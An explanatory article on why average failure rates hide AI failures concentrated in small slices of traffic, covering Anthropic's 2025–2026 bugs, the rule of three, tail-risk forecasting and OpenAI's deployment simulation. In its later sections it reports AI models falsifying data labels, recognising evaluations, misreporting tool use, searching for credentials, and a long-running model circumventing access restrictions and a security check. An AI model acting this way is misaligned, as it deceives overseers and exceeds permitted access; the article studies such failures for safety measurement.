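# Finding and Handling AI Misbehaviour That Averages Hide

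## Why a failure can be common in one place and invisible in the average

The operator of an AI system that serves millions of people usually tracks failures through an overall rate, the share of all answers or conversations that go wrong. This average can stay low and steady even when failures are common for one tool, language or group of customers, because that part of the traffic is too small to change it much. Fraud teams, content moderators and engineers who run large web services face the same problem, and an AI operator can borrow some of their methods.

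On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong machines. Engineers had configured these machines for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, or word-pieces, and short requests got worse answers there. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across machines, increased that share. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out to every platform on September 18.

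The size of this bug depends heavily on what one counts and where. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool. Amazon and Google offer Claude to their customers through the cloud services Bedrock and Vertex AI.

| What the figure counts | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Overall, from August 5 | about 0.8% |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Overall, worst hour of August 31 | 16% |
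| Users with at least one misrouted message | Claude Code, whole period | about 30% |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Misrouted requests | Google Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | under 0.0004% |

Anthropic correctly told customers on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. But nearly a third of the people using Claude Code in those weeks had encountered it, while on Vertex AI it affected fewer than four requests in a million.

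Anthropic's usual checks did not catch the fault. The full postmortem (Anthropic, 2026, in Chinese translation) lists these as benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers, and a first release to a small "canary" group. The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake (quoted in Willison, 2025). The evaluations were also noisy. For illustration, suppose 1,000 test questions had gone through the faulty router in mid-August, and a misrouted question was ten percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. About eight questions would have gone to the wrong machines, adding less than one wrong answer on average. That is too few to notice, because for a model that scores 90%, chance alone gives the number of right answers a standard deviation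 of nine or ten.

The evaluations probably did not all pass through the faulty router. Among other remedies, Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its actual production systems to catch errors like this one.

Users did notice, but engineers had trouble distinguishing their complaints from normal feedback. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the three bugs together produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change. In a comment included in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software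 engineer Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic's answer was to rely more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Hearn was discussing the last of the three bugs, but his point seems to apply to the first as well. Counting the short requests that reached long-context machines would have exposed the misrouting without anyone having to judge any answers.

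### The average as a weighted sum

Anyone who states a failure rate has chosen a unit of count, the thing the rate is a share of: a message, a conversation, a user, an account, a whole agent task. They have also chosen how much of the traffic to look at. A group is a part of the traffic marked off by setting, user, language, tool or time; statisticians call it a stratum, and machine-learning researchers often call it a slice. The within-group rate is the share of one group's traffic in which the failure occurs. The aggregate rate is the share of all traffic in which it occurs, taken over every group together. If the groups cover the whole traffic without overlapping, and the unit stays the same throughout, then

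R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where R is the aggregate rate, w is a group's share of the traffic and r is the rate within it.

A hypothetical assistant handles 10 million conversations a week. It uses a particular tool in 20,000 of them (0.2%), and 5% of those conversations go wrong, compared with 0.01% of the rest. That makes 1,000 failures a week with the tool and 998 without it, for an overall failure rate of about 0.02%. If conversations with the tool failed only as often as the rest, the overall rate would be 0.01%. Conversations with the tool therefore account for half of all failures but raise the overall rate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

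The overall failure rate in a random sample does not reliably show whether the tool is broken. Of 10,000 conversations drawn at random, only about 20 would involve the tool. The sample would contain two failures on average if the tool were broken and one if it were sound. A reviewer who found exactly two failures could not tell whether the tool was broken, because that result occurs in about 27% of samples with a broken tool and about 18% with a sound one. Even with the broken tool, about one sample in seven would contain no failures.

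The formula also determines how much an average can hide. A group can't add more to the aggregate rate than its share of the traffic, so if the rare tool failed every time, the assistant's aggregate rate would still be only 0.21%. Conversely, if the aggregate rate is R, the rate within a group whose share is w could be as high as R/w. For the rare tool, that maximum is 10%. A group whose share is smaller than R could be failing every time, so a customer who accounts for 0.01% of the assistant's conversations could be getting nothing but failures.

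The aggregate rate can also change when the rate within each group stays the same, because the groups' shares of the total have changed. If use of the rare tool grew to 2% of conversations, the aggregate rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.11%, even though the tool's own failure rate stayed the same. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic on August 29, when the million-token machines received more short requests. Nothing in McAllister's account suggests that the machines became worse at handling those requests that day.

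Dividing a group's share of the failures by its share of the traffic gives the ratio of its failure rate to the average rate, even when nobody has published either rate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real and mostly harmless case, in which OpenAI's models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 27 times as often under that setting as on average, and about 78 times as often as in the rest of the traffic. Some months earlier, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had found that use of the word was up by 175%, but even then its overall prevalence had not looked especially alarming. Staff could trace the cause once they noticed where the mentions clustered. This failure was also easy to count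 because a text search finds every "goblin", whereas most misbehaviour has no keyword to search for.

Medical imaging researchers call the same effect hidden stratification. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on models that had excellent overall scores but consistently failed on small, clinically important groups of cases. Such a model could miss a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer, for example.

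All the rates so far depend on somebody being able to recognise a failure on sight. In practice, an operator with millions of conversations relies on a detector, usually another model, and judges it by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company has to accept false positives to get useful recall on very rare events, much as an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

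A detector's precision depends partly on how common the failure is in the traffic it checks. Suppose the invented assistant's detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations. Run on all 10 million conversations, it catches about 1,800 real failures but raises roughly 100,000 false alarms, for a precision just under 2%. Run on only the rare tool's 20,000 conversations, where the failure is more common, the same detector catches 900 failures and raises 190 false alarms, for a precision of 83%.

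### What to count

The gap between 0.8% of requests and 30% of users in the Claude case comes mostly from the unit. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, then a user who makes k requests escapes every time with probability (1−p)^k, and meets at least one failure with probability

1 − (1−p)^k.

With p at 0.8% and k at 45, this comes to about 30%. A failure whose rate looks negligible per request can affect a large share of a service's heavy users.

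The match with Anthropic's figure is an illustration, not evidence that Claude Code users typically sent 45 requests. The rate was 20 times higher in the worst hour, when a user who sent two requests had a 29% chance of meeting the fault. Users also differ in how many requests they send. If half of them had sent five requests and half 85, the average would still be 45, but only about 27% would have met the fault, nearly all of them from the group that sent 85.

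Requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong machine, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose a user's 45 requests fall into three sessions of 15, and the first request of each session settles the route for the rest. The user is then exposed to the risk three times instead of 45, and the chance of being affected drops to 2.4%. But an affected user gets at least 15 bad answers in a row, compared with an average of 1.2 bad answers if requests were independent. Stickiness therefore lowers the number of people affected and makes things much worse for each of them, while the rate per request stays at 0.8%. The real figure of 30% must therefore have come from more separate routings than the simple formula suggests, or from the bad days at the end of August. Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages each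 affected user had, so the 30% could be mainly people with one poor answer or mainly people with ruined sessions.

The same formula covers agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Whether the task fails depends on whether the agent notices and repairs its errors, so the percentage of tasks that fail can be higher or lower than the percentage of steps that contain an error. Claude's ability to repair its own errors was one of the things that hid the routing bug.

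Counting by user instead of by message also changes whose experience the figure reflects. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Google, where Gmail used to report the percentage of requests that succeeded. The most active users of Google's office products are about 1,000 times as active as the least active, so they carry about 1,000 times the weight in that percentage. People also tend to give up when a service is down, which reduces the number of failed requests recorded, while programs may retry repeatedly and inflate it. Hauer and colleagues proposed calculating the minutes during which the service appeared to be up or down for each user, then adding those minutes together. They describe this as weighing each user equally, although the formula weights users by their minutes of activity. It is still a large improvement on a thousandfold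 bias. Giving up affects chatbot figures too. If a person leaves after three bad answers, those three failures are counted, but the conversations that person would have had next are not.

OpenAI's figures on users in distress are a rare public example of the same problem measured both by user and by message. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the message figure includes implicit signs while the user figure includes only explicit ones. Across the three categories, the share of users affected is three to seven times the share of messages.

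The right unit to count depends on the harm. Messages or tasks are the natural choice when the worry is a single catastrophic answer. Users are a better unit for harm that builds up over a relationship, and accounts may be better still where one person can open several. In the invented example, the 20,000 conversations with the rare tool might come from 20,000 people who tried it once, or from 2,000 people who had ten conversations each. In the second case, if failures occur independently, about 800 of the 2,000 people (40%) would meet a failure each week. The failure rate within the group is 5% per conversation in both cases, but an operator would presumably treat the second with more urgency.

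### Three ways of being small

A failure can be common in a rarely used setting and still barely change the overall rate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such case. On March 26, the company shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Sessions without such a pause were unaffected. The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Tests mostly run from start to finish without an hour's pause, which probably made the bug harder to catch. Engineers then took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered with their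 attempts to reproduce the bug.

An average can also hide a failure that affects only a small group of users. OpenAI estimated that about one message in 10,000 came from people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if ChatGPT had answered every one of those messages badly, its failure rate per message would have risen by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Such failures are harder to find by testing than those caused by a rare setting, because a tester can switch on a setting but can't become a particular kind of person or take on their history of conversations. The two cases can overlap, since some groups of users are defined by the features they use. In a Gmail outage described by Hauer and colleagues, only operations that opened attachments failed, so users who never opened attachments would not have noticed.

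The remaining case is a low-capacity channel, a route through which only a little can pass at a time. The standard example is fraud through small payments. These events can be common, but each is too small to attract scrutiny, and a rate that counts money or only serious incidents will barely reflect them, however many there are. Splitting the traffic into finer groups may not reveal the problem, because the amounts are small rather than the number of people or conversations involved. Adding up the amounts over time or across linked accounts may reveal it.

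### Concentrated, diffuse, or merely numerous

The rare tool's failure in the invented example is concentrated, meaning it is frequent in a small group and rare or absent elsewhere. A diffuse failure is about equally rare everywhere. Both kinds can produce the same aggregate rate, such as 0.02%, but they need different fixes. Somebody can find a broken tool and switch it off, while reducing a diffuse failure usually means improving the system as a whole. Another change in Anthropic's April update is closer to the diffuse kind. An added instruction telling Claude Code to keep its text short went out to everyone. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

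Some failures are so rare that they show up in practice only when volume is huge. At 10 million conversations a week, a one-in-a-million fault produces about ten cases a week. The risk to any single user is negligible, and an operator with a thousandth of the traffic would see about one case every two years. If traffic doubles, the number of cases doubles even though the system is no worse. Such failures can still matter a great deal when each is severe, but a rising count is weak evidence that the system has changed.

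One way to separate volume from concentration is to count how many conversations a person would need for an even chance of seeing a failure. In the invented example, that number is 14 for someone who uses the rare tool and about 6,900 in the rest of the traffic. Concentrated failures are therefore quick to reproduce once somebody knows where to look, which is an important reason to look for them.

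The most direct evidence on how often rare failures are concentrated comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They took templates of school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and gave them to three fairly small language models. On the templates they report, the models' error rates ranged from roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. In the most extreme cases, one value of one variable accounted for most of the errors. On a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. The model would correctly reduce the problem to 84 × 2/7 and then answer 12 instead of 24. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when a certain area was 35, and the model repeatedly had trouble with 35 × 43. On a problem about coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's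 errors occurred when there was one cup of water, and the model added an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons.

There are reasons to treat those percentages with caution. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a question several times and recorded a failure only when majority voting produced a wrong answer. Voting filters out one-off errors and keeps recurring ones, so it favours concentration, and they found that errors became more concentrated as the number of votes grew. They also left out combinations of model and template with too few errors to analyse. The concentration was uneven too, and on one template Gemini's errors were spread fairly widely across the values of every variable. School arithmetic with labelled blanks is also very different from live conversation, where nobody supplies the list of variables. Still, in most of the combinations tested, errors that would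 have passed for random noise in an overall score had specific and repeatable causes.

That result means a failure can only be called "diffuse" provisionally, relative to the groups somebody has thought to compare. The juggling errors might look random when sorted by the juggler's name, but sorting them by the fraction of blue balls makes the cause obvious. The 998 weekly failures outside the invented assistant's rare tool may be evenly spread, or they may include a second cluster that nobody has identified yet.

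Several concentrated failures can also look like a single widespread one. The three changes that Anthropic identified in April 2026 affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, and their combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and fixed the last of the three problems on April 20.

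## What testing before release can and cannot rule out

The Claude faults of August 2025 and March 2026 both reached users although Anthropic's tests had found nothing alarming. A clean test result still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. How tight that limit is depends on how many tests were run and which parts of the traffic they covered.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can then ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, say a 5% chance:

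(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

The rule is a standard tool in drug safety, where a trial may end without any cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it applies to whole trials and to subgroups, such as one age group or sex. Regulators want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after a drug is on sale. The review warns that this can make an effect nobody saw in trials look more common than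 it is, because the rule gives an upper bound, which is a poor estimate of the actual rate.

For the invented assistant, 10,000 tests without a failure would put the overall failure rate below 0.03%. At 10 million conversations a week, that still allows up to 3,000 failures, more than the roughly 2,000 the assistant actually has.

Only about 20 of those 10,000 tests would use the rare tool. With so few tests, the exact bound on the tool's failure rate is 14%, slightly below the approximation of 3/20, or 15%. A tool that fails 5% of the time would still pass all 20 tests with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. To bring the bound down to 1%, a tester needs about 300 tests of the tool without a failure. That takes about 150,000 conversations drawn at random, or 300 selected because they use the tool.

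| Clean tests | Part of the traffic | 95% upper bound | Weekly failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | All conversations | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 20 | Rare tool | 14% | about 2,800 |
| 300 | Rare tool | 1% | 200 |
| 0 | Any group with no tests | 100% | every conversation in the group |

All of this assumes that the tester recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles, and 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 6,000 failures a week.

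Independence is harder to judge. A team might produce 10,000 test questions by writing 100 templates and varying each one 100 times. If all versions of a template pass or fail together, the team has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Kim and colleagues found errors that depended on a single number within a template, so variations of a template do provide some evidence, but probably less than the same number of unrelated questions.

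OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why the number of tests matters. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. With only 100 Astra runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for these runs, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation, which is fairly strong evidence that Astra falsifies labels less often when the prompt explains the harm.

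That conclusion covers only the simulated task. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test doesn't sample its behaviour in real use, and running the same test more times won't help.

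### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the hundredth try, and some requests come much closer to succeeding than others. A tester who records only pass or fail loses this information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test set.

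A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to that exact query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers. For a specific answer, the tester can use less computation by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Many queries that look safe have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

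The next step is to rank the queries by elicitation probability. Among 1,000 test queries, the tenth highest probability marks roughly the top 1%, and the highest marks roughly the top 0.1%. A deployment of 100,000 queries should contain something from the top 0.001%, which a test of 1,000 will usually lack. These cut-offs are called quantiles, and the problem is to estimate the ones too extreme to read directly from the test results.

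Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to do this. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values settle into one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed score

ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is the elicitation probability. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into a Gumbel tail

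log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares. They extend the line until the share of queries above it is 1/n, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert that score back into a probability.

In effect, log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, using invented numbers and two points instead of ten, that the highest probability among 1,000 queries is 10⁻² and the tenth highest is 10⁻³. The tenth highest stands in for the highest among 100 queries, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. Further cuts of a third give 1.33 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about 5%, and 0.89 at 100,000. A tester would therefore forecast that the best of 100,000 queries succeeds about 13% of the time, although none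 of the 1,000 tested succeeded more than 1% of the time.

The same line can also be used to forecast how many queries will exceed some threshold and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will be bad. That chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, for the same reason that a heavy user is likely to encounter a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then divided these into small sets for testing and large sets to simulate deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the full range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close.

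A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error over the full range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the margin were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms.

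The direction of the errors matters more for safety, since an underestimate can make a dangerous model look fit for release. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, underestimated it 72% of the time. The simpler method has the same weakness as an overall average, because the thousands of ordinary queries determine the shape of the curve and the few extreme ones don't follow it. For the share of queries above a threshold, the log-normal forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of several thousand, and the Gumbel ones by a factor of about six.

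Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular answer, which isn't quite what an operator wants to know. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 or more complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The team also tested the method on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular use. They forecast whether any of a large number of prompts would make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer, and the forecasts were again more accurate than the log-normal ones. But the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has to do more than pick an option.

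The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. It therefore can't predict failures in a group that is missing from the test set. If no test conversation uses the invented assistant's rare tool, the ten highest scores all come from other conversations, and extending the line only predicts more extreme scores for conversations like those. A random sample may not be much better. On average, fewer than two of 900 conversations would use the tool, and about one sample in six would have none. Most of the ten highest scores would then come from conversations without the tool and determine the slope, while a deployment of 90,000 conversations would include about 180 that use it.

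Later work has mostly kept this assumption. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that risk estimates from 30% of a set of harmful queries reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70%. They made the set by rewording each of 309 requests 25 times and then split it at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both parts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their worst cases can be forecast more accurately, and it also simulates deployment by splitting tasks at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to estimate individual small probabilities, which could replace the raw elicitation probabilities in the forecast. This would improve the forecast's fitted line but wouldn't account for a group of queries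 missing from the test set.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold well beyond that, but this is also uncertain, and checking it directly would take millions or billions of queries.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test questions resemble real use by taking them from real conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders count the known kinds. After the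 release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic, so anyone with the data can check the forecasts made before release.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Most of the rates were between 1 and 350 per 100,000 assistant replies.

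The team compared the method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a category's real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). This is a small sample, and three of the older method's six errors came from its extremism prompts, which had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change. In real traffic, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with one release, fell to 0.8 with the next and then rose to 4.6.

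Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The team also compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Deployment simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the preregistered scoring rule. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and simulation was closer in 8 of them. Operators mostly want warning of large changes, so this result counts in the method's favour, but it is hardly decisive.

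The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of about three. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1 was released.

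To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The user messages in that comparison come from conversations with the same model, so any large remaining gap must come from the simulated environment. The team concluded that most of the error did, and suspected a difference between the software that generated replies in simulation and in production, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking needs a working browser tool. A simulation that gets one tool slightly wrong can miss most of the failures that depend on it, even while its forecasts for ordinary conversation remain good.

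Forecasts from public data have a similar weakness. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made the same kind of forecast using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. But in six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

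OpenAI says the rarest failure the simulation can detect in practice is one that occurs in about one in 200,000 messages. This figure presumably reflects the samples for the three earlier models, which had about 200,000 conversations each. In a sample of that size, a failure at that rate would appear once on average and not at all 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours at once. With about 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, a behaviour would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. The audit found no new misbehaviour above the threshold. The evidence that it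 detects every behaviour that occurs ten times is thin, because the only example is calculator hacking, which was fairly common when it appeared.

A sample of 700,000 conversations would be more than enough for the invented assistant's rare tool, if the simulation reproduced the tool faithfully. The sample would include about 1,400 conversations with the tool and 70 failures. For a group a hundred times smaller, with the same 5% failure rate, a sample of that size would include 14 conversations, and about half of such samples would contain no failures.

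Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. The invented assistant would have such a failure about once a week. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which here means testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting the totals for the uneven sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also addresses the difficulty of measuring low rates. It proposes a method that estimates the probability of a rare behaviour and describes the kinds of prompts that produce it. Neither approach would help much with a failure that depends on a new feature, because old conversations contain no examples of people using it.

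OpenAI's simulation left out the company's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Temporary Chats and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded requests through the API (the route by which other companies' software uses the models), traffic from the programming agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attachment. None of these groups was tested, so the results place no limit on their failure rates. The simulation could not have revealed a fault that affected only attachments, as the Gmail outage did. It probably would also have missed a fault like Anthropic's memory bug of March 2026, because replaying the text of a conversation doesn't recreate the long pause that triggered the bug.

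Replayed conversations have one clear advantage over purpose-built tests because models have more trouble recognising them as evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Good behaviour in replayed conversations is therefore less likely to occur only because the model recognises that it is being tested.

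That advantage may be shrinking for agents. By September 2026, OpenAI was simulating its own staff's Codex tasks, with another model standing in for the tools. In 54,218 of these simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The lower total hides an increase in flags for searching for credentials. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a flag rate of up to one in 18,000 tasks.

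### Limited release as a further test

An operator can also release a model to a small part of traffic first, where real users supply the settings, histories and pauses that a simulation may get wrong. If the invented assistant's new version handled a random 1% of conversations for a week, that would be 100,000 conversations, and 200 of them would use the rare tool. About ten of those 200 would go wrong, and the chance that none would is negligible.

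Someone still has to notice the failures. The 1% release would contain about 20 failures, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of its conversations at random would most likely find none. Anthropic's routing bug went unnoticed in this way during a first release to a small group. Finding such cases takes users' reports, automatic monitors or a more deliberate audit of live conversations. A limited release also harms real people when it goes wrong.

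OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that a limited release to staff revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods, the same one that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it got around restrictions on outside access and submitted them to a public code repository. In another, it deliberately worked around a security check to try to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve.

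Earlier models had met similar restrictions and usually given up. This may be why the old evaluations missed the problem, since OpenAI had built them for models that work on shorter tasks. Small risks add up over a long task. For illustration, if a model had a 0.1% chance of trying something forbidden at each attempt, and attempts were independent, it would misbehave in 0.2% of tasks if it stopped after two attempts and in 63% if it made 1,000. A clean record on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about long ones, which are in effect another untested group.

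Checking actions one at a time was also the wrong way to count some of these failures. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result that no user would have approved. A grader that looked only at single actions might have reported a failure rate of zero for a task that had clearly gone wrong.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Replaying known incidents is a good way to check that a repair works, but it covers only settings where somebody has already noticed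 a failure.

Keeping the release internal didn't fully contain its effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the programming contest had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it. The leak exposed a useful technique and did little damage. An operator who relies on limited release has to consider whether the first failure could be irreversible.

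The choice of users also affects the result. Compared with a random 1% of customers, a company's own staff probably use the programming tools far more and are less likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI likewise treats its simulation of staff traffic mainly as evidence about internal use.

OpenAI restored limited access to the long-running model, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. It did not publish how many tasks the model carried out in that time, so outsiders can't work out how high the failure rate could still be.

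## Measuring rare failures in live traffic

After a full release, an operator can see how people use a system, but nobody can read 10 million conversations a week. Social media companies have long had the same problem with posts that break their rules. They usually track prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, and estimate it by labelling a sample of what users have seen.

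### Why views and not posts

Facebook explained in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) why it samples views to measure violating content. Content does harm when people see it, and some posts get far more views than others. Suppose 999 violating posts have ten views each and one has a million. Removing only the 999 would eliminate 99.9% of the violating posts but only about 1% of the harmful views. Sampling views makes a post with a million views a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The company compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

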